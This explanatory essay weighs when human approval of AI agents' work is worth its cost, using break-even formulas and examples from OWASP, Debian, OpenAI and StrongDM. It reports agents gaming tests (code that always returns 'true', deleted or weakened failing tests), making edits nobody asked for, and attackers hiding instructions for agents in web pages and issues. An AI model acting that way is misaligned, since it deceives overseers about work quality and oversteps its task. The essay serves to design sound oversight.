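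In another case, the code swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed this in all five reviews and each time stated the swapped figures as the correct rule. Google's Gemini caught it every time. But a reviewer from another company won't always catch what Claude misses. OpenAI's Codex missed the fuel error too, and its results matched Claude's on all five functions in that experiment. Amazon's Q, which runs on an older Claude model, missed a fault in ship identification numbers that the newer Claude always caught. In every review, all four models missed a violation of a medical coding rule.

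These experiments are very small, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test the theory. The written tests that caught every bug had an unfair advantage because their author knew where the bugs were. An accident in the setup of an early run was just as informative. The comments in the code stated the specialist rules, so the reviewer could compare the code with them. Zietsman had to remove the rules to test the reviewer without a reference.

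The astronomy system offers a little evidence that sharing a developer with the reviewer isn't decisive. In five trials, the model that wrote the code came from the same company as the reviewer. The reviewer rejected its submissions an average of 2.8 times per trial, at least as often as it rejected work from other companies' models. There was no obvious favouritism, though five trials are too few to rule it out.

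An AI reviewer can lack the facts it needs even if it comes from a different company than the model that wrote the text. Neither model can tell from the words "keeps you dry on every hike" whether a jacket is waterproof. Giving the reviewer the jacket's data sheet is likely to help more than switching to another company's model.

### Dividing the checking between programs, AI and people

An ordinary program should check anything the shop can state as an exact rule. It can confirm that prices haven't changed and that no jacket is described as "waterproof" when its data sheet lists it as "water-resistant". It will check the last jacket as strictly as the first. For software, Zietsman similarly recommends starting with written requirements and automatic tests, and using AI review only for what they can't cover.

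The AI reviewer fits best between the writing agent and the product manager. It can look for subtler problems, such as a washing instruction that has lost its meaning in the friendlier version, and send its objections back to the agent. A false rejection at this stage uses computing time and requires another draft, but takes no human attention. Zhou chose the model that caught the most defects and accepted that it also rejected the most sound changes. Zhou's system allows five attempts by default, and each false rejection uses one up. With one of the coding models, three out of ten trials failed because they ran out of attempts. The reviewer keeps no memory of earlier submissions, because a claim that somebody has already approved the work can make AI reviewers more lenient.

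The same strictness would be a nuisance if the objections went straight to a person. At the false rejection rate of Zhou's strictest reviewer, the product manager would receive objections to about 2,300 sound descriptions. At the lowest rate that Shen and colleagues measured, the number would be around 230. So a company might use a strict setting while the agent can still revise its work and a more lenient one for objections that reach a human.

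This arrangement resembles the measure developers in the survey ranked highest, a review before the work reaches anyone else. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors go through AI review first, but caution that it may not be enough to free reviewers for larger questions. Whether it helps may depend on the team. Agarwal and colleagues used 3,100 blog posts and forum threads to build a theory that a team's expertise and review process determine whether AI improves or harms its software. The theory is based on practitioners' opinions and still needs testing.

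The product manager should get the questions that depend on knowledge outside the text, such as whether a data sheet is out of date, whether two conflicting sources can both be right, and whether the shop wants to make a particular promise. For each unresolved objection, the page should show him the exact source passage, as the court assistant did for the students.

He should also read a random sample of the descriptions that the AI reviewer passed, without seeing its verdict first. If he reads only the flagged ones, he will learn how often the AI flags descriptions wrongly but not what it misses. Planting a few errors in the sample would show how reliably he catches them himself.

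## When is human approval worth its cost, and when could it be dropped?

Human approval is worth its cost when the errors it stops would have cost more than the reviewing. This depends on how often the AI is wrong, how many of its errors reviewers catch and how much harm an error does once live. A company can drop routine approval once it has shown that errors in its own work are very rare or cheap to correct. Two teams that stopped requiring human review, at OpenAI and the security company StrongDM, described their methods in detail but gave no error rates.

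### The break-even error rate

Suppose a share p of the AI's items are faulty and the reviewer catches a share c of the faulty ones. An error that goes live costs L more than the same error would have cost if the reviewer had caught it, and each review costs r. Reviewing one item then saves p × c × L on average, so review pays when

p × c × L > r

The break-even error rate is r / (c × L), where r is the cost of a review, c is the share of faults it catches and L is the loss from each error. Physicians checking AI-drafted replies catch about 33% of faults. At that rate, a $10 review pays for itself once more than about 6% of items are faulty if an error costs $500. If an error costs $50,000, the threshold is about 0.06%, or one faulty item in 1,650. When an AI is wrong 1% of the time, each $10 review prevents an average of $1.65 in losses if errors cost $500 and $165 if they cost $50,000,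 so it is worth its cost only in the second case.

False rejections raise the break-even rate. If the reviewer wrongly stops 10% of sound items and each costs $20 to sort out, the rate for the $500 error rises from about 6% to about 7%. The cost of review should also include delay, which grows quickly once a reviewer's day is nearly full.

In the clothing shop, suppose the product manager costs $40 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each description. Reading all 4,000 costs about $1,330. If he catches a third of the 40 false "waterproof" claims, or about 13, the shop pays about $100 for each one, which is worthwhile only if a false claim would cost more than that in refunds and lost customers. If he reads only the 200 rain jacket descriptions, he catches the same 13 for about $5 each, but someone has to know in advance that the false claims are in those descriptions.

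A single average also doesn't distinguish subtle faults from glaring ones. Suppose the agent wipes the catalogue in one of every 1,000 runs, each wipe would cost $100,000, and a five-minute look at the summary of changes would catch it 99% of the time. That look saves an average of $99 per run and costs about $3. So a short look at each release can be worth keeping even when reading every item is not.

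If automatic checks run before the human review, p and c should describe only the faults that remain. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, the testers blocked 143 on their own, but only six of those had got past the company's classifier. With the classifier in place, the testers' work was worth about a twenty-fourth as much as it was alone.

### Inspect everything or nothing

The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a similar rule for factories in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). A factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is higher than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defective part into the finished product. If the share is lower, it should inspect none.

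Deming's rule is the break-even formula for an inspector who catches every error. If a review costs $10 and an error costs $500, inspection is worthwhile under the rule when the error rate is above 2%. If reviewers catch only a third of errors, the threshold rises to 6%. A company whose AI is wrong 4% of the time would therefore lose money on review if it relied on Deming's rule and its reviewers caught only a third of errors.

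*Counting the Bandages*, a preprint by an independent researcher, also accounts for the reviewer's choice of how long to check. In one of its examples, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find a fault that is present and ten minutes to repair it, while a missed fault leads to 600 minutes of lost time. Finding a fault therefore saves 590 minutes, and each early minute of checking has about a one in five chance of finding a fault if there is one. If p is the probability that the output has a fault, an early minute of checking saves about p × 590 / 5 minutes on average, which exceeds one minute when p is above 0.85%.

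Above that threshold, the ideal reviewer keeps checking until the chance that a fault will escape falls to 0.85%. So if the AI improves from a 20% error rate to 5%, the ideal reviewer spends less time checking but lets through as many faults as before. The output has fewer faults only when the AI's own error rate falls below 0.85%. These are predictions from a model with one possible fault per draft, and the preprint does not test them on people.

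Its experiment with an AI reviewer used a simpler calculation. A full check covered nine lines at a stated three minutes each, or 27 minutes in total, and an escaped error counted as a loss of 600 minutes. A full check was therefore worthwhile when more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. The reviewer behaved almost as Deming would have advised. When it received the true error rate, it checked either all nine lines or none in 96% of its reviews, and it switched from one to the other at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%.

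When the instructions gave the error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, 29 of 40 reviews checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when the instructions gave the true rate. Understating the rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. A company that sets its level of review by a vendor's accuracy claim could make the same mistake.

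In the same preprint's model, being too suspicious of the AI is safer than being too trusting. If the true rate is well above the threshold, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times better than it is loses 33.5 minutes per item in the first example, while one who thinks it is ten times worse loses only about seven.

### How much evidence it takes to stop reviewing

Before dropping review, a company needs to know that its error rate is below break-even, and showing this takes more good results than it might seem. *Counting the Bandages* recommends dividing three by the threshold to find roughly how many drafts must be audited, with no faults found, for 95% confidence that the error rate is below it. That means 352 drafts for the 0.85% threshold and about 67 for the 4.5% one. In the experiment, a small model produced 140 briefs with no errors of its own, so review could have been skipped where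 the threshold was 4.5%.

For the $10 reviews, the company would need about 50 clean audits before dropping approval if an error costs $500, and about 5,000 if it costs $50,000. At $10 an audit, the total in each case is roughly the cost of one escaped error. That seems a reasonable price for ending the reviews, but $10 is a low estimate because an audit has to find nearly every fault. If the auditor misses two-thirds of them, as the ordinary reviewer does, the company needs three times as many clean audits. A company that already reviews everything could collect this evidence by reading some items much more carefully than usual.

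The count covers one kind of task and one version of the AI. When the supplier replaces the model, or the shop moves the agent from product descriptions to its returns policy, the old audits no longer show the error rate. Audits also reveal little about disasters that happen once in 10,000 runs.

### Making errors cheaper

The company can also reduce L, so that an escaped error matters less. *GoEX* (Patil et al., 2024), an early paper on this approach for AI agents, argued that people often find it easier to judge an action by its result than beforehand. It proposed running agents in a system that can undo their actions and that limits the possible damage from actions nobody can undo.

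Being able to undo a change reduces the loss only if somebody notices the error. Suppose a wrong size chart costs the shop $50 a day in returns and normally stays up for ten days, so that L is $500. If monitoring reveals the error within a day and the shop restores the old chart, L falls to $50, and the break-even error rate rises from 6% to about 61%. Almost no AI that a company would use is wrong that often, so routine approval would be a waste. If nobody monitors the returns, L stays at $500 even if the old chart is easy to restore.

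Gradual release has the same limitation, so it is a poor reason to drop review if the trial usually misses faults. If the shop shows a change to 5% of visitors and the trial always reveals a fault, L falls from $500 to $25. Review at $10 an item would then lose money even if every item were faulty. But if the trial reveals only 40% of faults, the average loss per fault is still $310, and the break-even rate rises only to about 10%.

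Neither method helps much with an email to 12,000 customers or a leaked password. A company can delay the action or limit its size, but otherwise L doesn't change, and approval is hardest to replace in these cases.

### Reading a sample

Reviewing a random sample of 100 pages takes the product manager 50 minutes, while reviewing the shop's whole catalogue would take 33 hours. If 1% of the pages in a batch are faulty, the sample has about a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If he finds a false claim, he can hold the whole batch.

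He also has to recognise the fault. If he catches only a third of the faulty pages he reads, his chance of catching at least one in the sample falls to 28%. He would need to read about 900 pages to raise that chance to 95%, compared with about 300 if he never missed a faulty page.

Deming's rule excludes sampling because it assumes a stable process in which each part has the same independent chance of being defective. A factory that already knows its average defect rate then learns nothing about the remaining parts by inspecting a few. But all 40 of the shop's faults came from one bad substitution, so finding one is enough to expose the rest. Sampling is therefore most useful against systematic errors and sudden changes, such as a new model that handles fabric terms worse than the old one.

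Checking a sample is nearly useless for catching a single serious fault. If one of the 4,000 pages contains a dangerous washing instruction, a sample of 100 has a 2.5% chance of including that page.

### A person approves everything

The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, takes the strict position. It calls for every AI-generated change to have a human owner and a developer's explicit approval before merging. That approval is supposed to mean that the developer has reviewed and understood the change, and an AI reviewer's approval is no substitute.

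Security is the best argument for this rule. The break-even formula treats errors as accidents that occur at a steady rate, but an attacker chooses where to strike. OWASP lists issue reports, documentation, web pages and error messages as places where an attacker can hide instructions for an agent. If a company exempts some kinds of change from review because they have been harmless so far, an attacker who learns of the exemption has good reason to exploit it. The clean audits used to justify the exemption measured accidents, not the risk of a deliberate attack.

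According to OWASP, agents also routinely make edits nobody asked for to build settings, unrelated tests and lists of required packages, and reviewers who concentrate on the requested change miss them. Its guidance calls this the most common failure of review in agentic coding. This supports looking at every file in a change, because the description alone doesn't show how risky the change is. It also implies that people who formally review a whole change often miss parts of it.

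The other argument is that somebody should be answerable. In August 2026 the developers of Debian, a free operating system that volunteers maintain, voted on eight proposals about AI. Under the winning text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), contributors should "understand, review, test, and, where appropriate, modify" AI-assisted output, and they remain responsible for everything they submit. It defeated a proposed ban by 287 votes to 115. Debian also expects contributors to discuss large automated changes beforehand and to have an accountable person oversee them.

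Debian's resolution asks contributors to review their own AI-assisted work but does not add a requirement that a second person approve it. This is weaker than the rule Newman and colleagues describe, in which Debian, like OWASP, requires human review of every pull request. According to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, Debian's existing reviews continue as before, and the reviewer may not know whether a person or a model wrote the change. OWASP's rule may not require a second person either, since the approving developer could be the one who ran the agent.

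Still, an owner who understands the change is useful even if she catches few errors, because she can repair it when it fails. Companies seem to be losing some of this understanding. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% of those who answered said authors were more often unable to explain their own changes than before AI-assisted coding, while 26% said this happened less often.

But a signature doesn't create that understanding. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. If the shop's owner gives the product manager two hours to approve 4,000 descriptions, the approval log will later show the false claims as the manager's decision, but it won't show that the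 owner's deadline made errors almost certain.

Ben Green raised a related objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), based on 41 policies. He found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable because a human is nominally in charge. He proposed that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it, not that governments should remove the humans. For a gate, that would mean planting errors to measure the reviewer's catch rate and giving the reviewer enough time to achieve that rate.

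Older evidence suggests that approval by the wrong person achieves little. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reports on surveys by DORA, a research programme on software delivery. Teams that needed approval from a manager or an outside board delivered changes more slowly and took longer to recover from failures, and their changes failed no less often. They did worse than teams with no approval process. These findings are correlations in self-reported data from a time when people wrote the code, and some companies may have created boards because they already had problems. The book recommends review by colleagues close to the work, so the evidence counts against distant approvers more than against human review.

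### Approval by risk

The formula supports treating changes differently, because the cost of an error varies much more than the cost of a review. The table assumes a $10 review that catches a third of faults. The losses are invented, but a shop might plausibly use similar figures.

| Change | Cost of an error that goes live | Break-even error rate | What the shop might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling on a help page | $20 | Over 100% | Publish, and read an occasional sample |
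| Friendlier wording with no factual claims | $100 | 30% | Publish, and sample each batch |
| A claim such as "waterproof" | $500 | 6% | Check against the data sheet, and have a person read what fails |
| An email to 12,000 customers | $5,000 | 0.6% | Require one approval |
| A payment to a new supplier, or a change to the database's structure | $50,000 | 0.06% | Require approval by someone who did not order the work |

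Selective review may also improve the reviews that remain. Suppose a reviewer handles 50 changes a day and 1% of them are faulty. Five of the changes could each cost $50,000 if faulty, and the other 45 could each cost $500. If he catches 33% of the faults in both groups, reviewing the five saves $825 a day on average, while reviewing the other 45 saves $74 and costs $450. If he skips the 45 and the extra time raises his catch rate on the five to 50%, reviewing them saves $1,250 a day. Nobody has measured whether extra time raises catch rates at a gate, and it won't help a reviewer who lacks the relevant knowledge.

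AWS says the aim is to pause an agent only where human judgment changes the outcome. This is a stricter test than whether an action is high-risk, because the reviewer must also be able to recognise the problem. A payment to the wrong account number may be very expensive, but a manager who sees only the number can't tell that it is wrong.

The AWS baseline comes closer to requiring approval for everything than its warning about rubber-stamping suggests. Even a low-risk write needs one reviewer, and the strictest approval, which also covers messages to outsiders, may require several people or confirmation through a separate channel. The shop's 4,000 descriptions would all have to wait for a reviewer. Standing approvals would have to provide most of the relief for an overloaded reviewer.

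Anthropic made automatic approval of an agent's individual actions the default on several plans, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The formula can justify this advice even though Anthropic found that testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a mistake would cost $1 million and a reviewer catches just 5% of mistakes, a $10 review still pays whenever more than one change in 5,000 is faulty. Anthropic's post does not define "high-stakes", so each team has to decide which changes to exempt from review.

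Two customers in Anthropic's post show how a company can drop approval of each step but keep review of the finished work. A team at Adobe uses agents to build pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight. At both companies, engineers receive finished pull requests to review.

The hard part is assigning each task a risk level. The level should depend on what actually changed, so that a new claim about performance moves a product description up a level. A shop that sorted its work by task labels might have treated "Change the wording of a product page" as low risk and published the "waterproof" claims without review. AWS also recommends using signals from the request, such as its frequency, timing and recent anomalies. Under such a rule, a job that changes 4,000 pages could need approval even if a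 change to one page does not. People with a deadline will also be tempted to describe a change as minor. Reviewing a random sample from the lowest level is the simplest way to find out whether the sorting works.

### No routine human review

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Over five months, three engineers used the company's coding agent, Codex, to produce about a million lines of code in some 1,500 merged pull requests. The team later grew to seven. People may review pull requests but don't have to. Agents review one another's changes, revise them until the agent reviewers approve them, and often merge their own work. Lopopolo justifies this by saying that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

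A million lines over 1,500 requests is about 670 lines per request. Each engineer averaged 3.5 requests a day, or more than 2,300 lines. No engineer could read that much closely every day and do anything else. Mandatory review would have either slowed the work greatly or led engineers to approve requests without reading them.

The better argument for dropping approval is that people can use the time they save to turn errors into automatic rules, which fix every later item as well as the one a reviewer would have caught. Lopopolo's team records review comments and user-reported bugs as documentation or as rules that the software enforces. In the shop, the product manager could spend 33 hours reading descriptions and perhaps find 13 false claims, or he could spend an afternoon with a programmer on a rule that compares "waterproof" with the data sheet. If the data sheets are right, the rule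 would find all 40 false claims, and it would find new ones in later descriptions.

StrongDM, which makes software that controls access to company systems, went further with a rule that code "must not be reviewed by humans" (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). The team relies on testing instead. Ordinary tests were not enough because agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned "true" to pass a narrow test. The team now uses scenarios, which describe what a user should be able to do from start to finish, and often keeps them outside the code. An AI model judges what share of the attempts at these scenarios would probably satisfy the user.

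The team built working imitations of six outside services, including Slack and Google Docs, to run the scenarios against. It can run thousands an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to provoke in the real services. These tests are a good substitute for some human checking because they show what happens when a service fails halfway through a request, which a person reading code has to imagine.

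The tests still can't find a problem that nobody has represented in them. If the imitation of Slack lacks a quirk of the real one, code that breaks on that quirk will pass every scenario. The model that judges the results may also miss the same problems as the model that wrote the code. OWASP adds that agents delete failing tests, weaken them or write tests that confirm the faulty behaviour. Denying the agent access to the scenarios removes much of that risk, but somebody still has to decide what the scenarios should test for, and that person's judgment matters as much as a reviewer's would.

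Responsibility is also harder to assign. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts the usual way of assigning responsibility for software and that existing regulation is not prepared for it. The company presumably remains liable to its customers, but when no employee has read the code, it would have to rely on the quality of its tests to show that it took reasonable care, which may be difficult.

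Errors are also much more likely to be easy to put right in OpenAI's product than in StrongDM's. OpenAI's was an internal beta with hundreds of users inside the company and some outside testers, so a fault usually annoyed a colleague and was quickly repaired. StrongDM's software controls access to servers, so a fault could let an intruder steal data, and fixing it later would not get the data back. Under the break-even formula, the same error rate could justify dropping review for OpenAI's product and keeping it for StrongDM's.

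Lopopolo writes that such light gates would be irresponsible where agents produce less, that other teams should not expect the same results without similar investment, and that nobody yet knows how well the code will hold together over years. An early drawback was that the team spent every Friday, a fifth of the working week, cleaning up poor AI-written code, until it gave most of that work to agents as well. *Harness Engineering*, a response with nearly the same title on the website of the software developer Martin Fowler, takes the milder view that good automatic controls direct human input to where it matters most, without necessarily eliminating it.

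### Did nothing get worse?

Neither McCarthy nor Lopopolo reports how many faults reached users or compares the product with one that people had reviewed. Lopopolo's team estimates that it worked about ten times as fast as it would have by hand, but developers are poor judges of how AI affects their speed. *Counting the Bandages* cites an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which developers misjudged this effect by about 40 percentage points.

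Other reassuring figures have similar weaknesses. Anthropic reports that users of its automatic approval on business plans produce about 25% more pull requests, but this measures the amount of output, not whether it was sound. The nearly flat merge rate at the company that moved some requests to automatic approval is no better as evidence. None of these measures includes faults that nobody has noticed yet, which are the kind that dropping review would be expected to increase.

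*Counting the Bandages* proposes a more useful measure. Someone audits finished work from both arrangements without knowing which is which. The company then divides the time saved per item by the extra errors per item to find how long an error can take to fix before the faster arrangement stops saving time. The preprint applies this to an experiment in which consultants received a task that AI handled badly. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it finished in 26.2 minutes instead of 37.7, but only 60% got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those working without AI. The AI saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix, though it would have looked like a clear success if only the time saved had been reported.

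A company could run the same comparison before dropping a gate. It could send half of its low-risk changes straight to the live system, keep approval for the other half, and audit a random sample of both a month later. The test would have to be large if errors are rare, and it would be unwise for changes that nobody can undo.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

For some systems, a company may not be free to decide based on cost alone. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for problems, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system safely. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias.

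The duty applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, which fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, grading students, assessing people's creditworthiness and some kinds of police work. The second covers AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts, or that is itself a regulated product, as some medical devices are. An agent that rewrites product descriptions falls outside both groups, and so do most coding agents. Companies that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

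The EU postponed these duties through an amendment that took effect in July 2026. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

Article 14 does not generally require a human gate. Under the article, a bank could let a high-risk system produce credit assessments without a person approving each one, if trained staff could follow the system's work, overrule it and shut it down. Other laws, including the EU's data protection rules on automated decisions, may require more. The article also sets no minimum catch rate, so Green's objection still applies to a company that appoints an overseer and never tests whether she notices errors.

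The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second person for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it treats the requirement as disproportionate.
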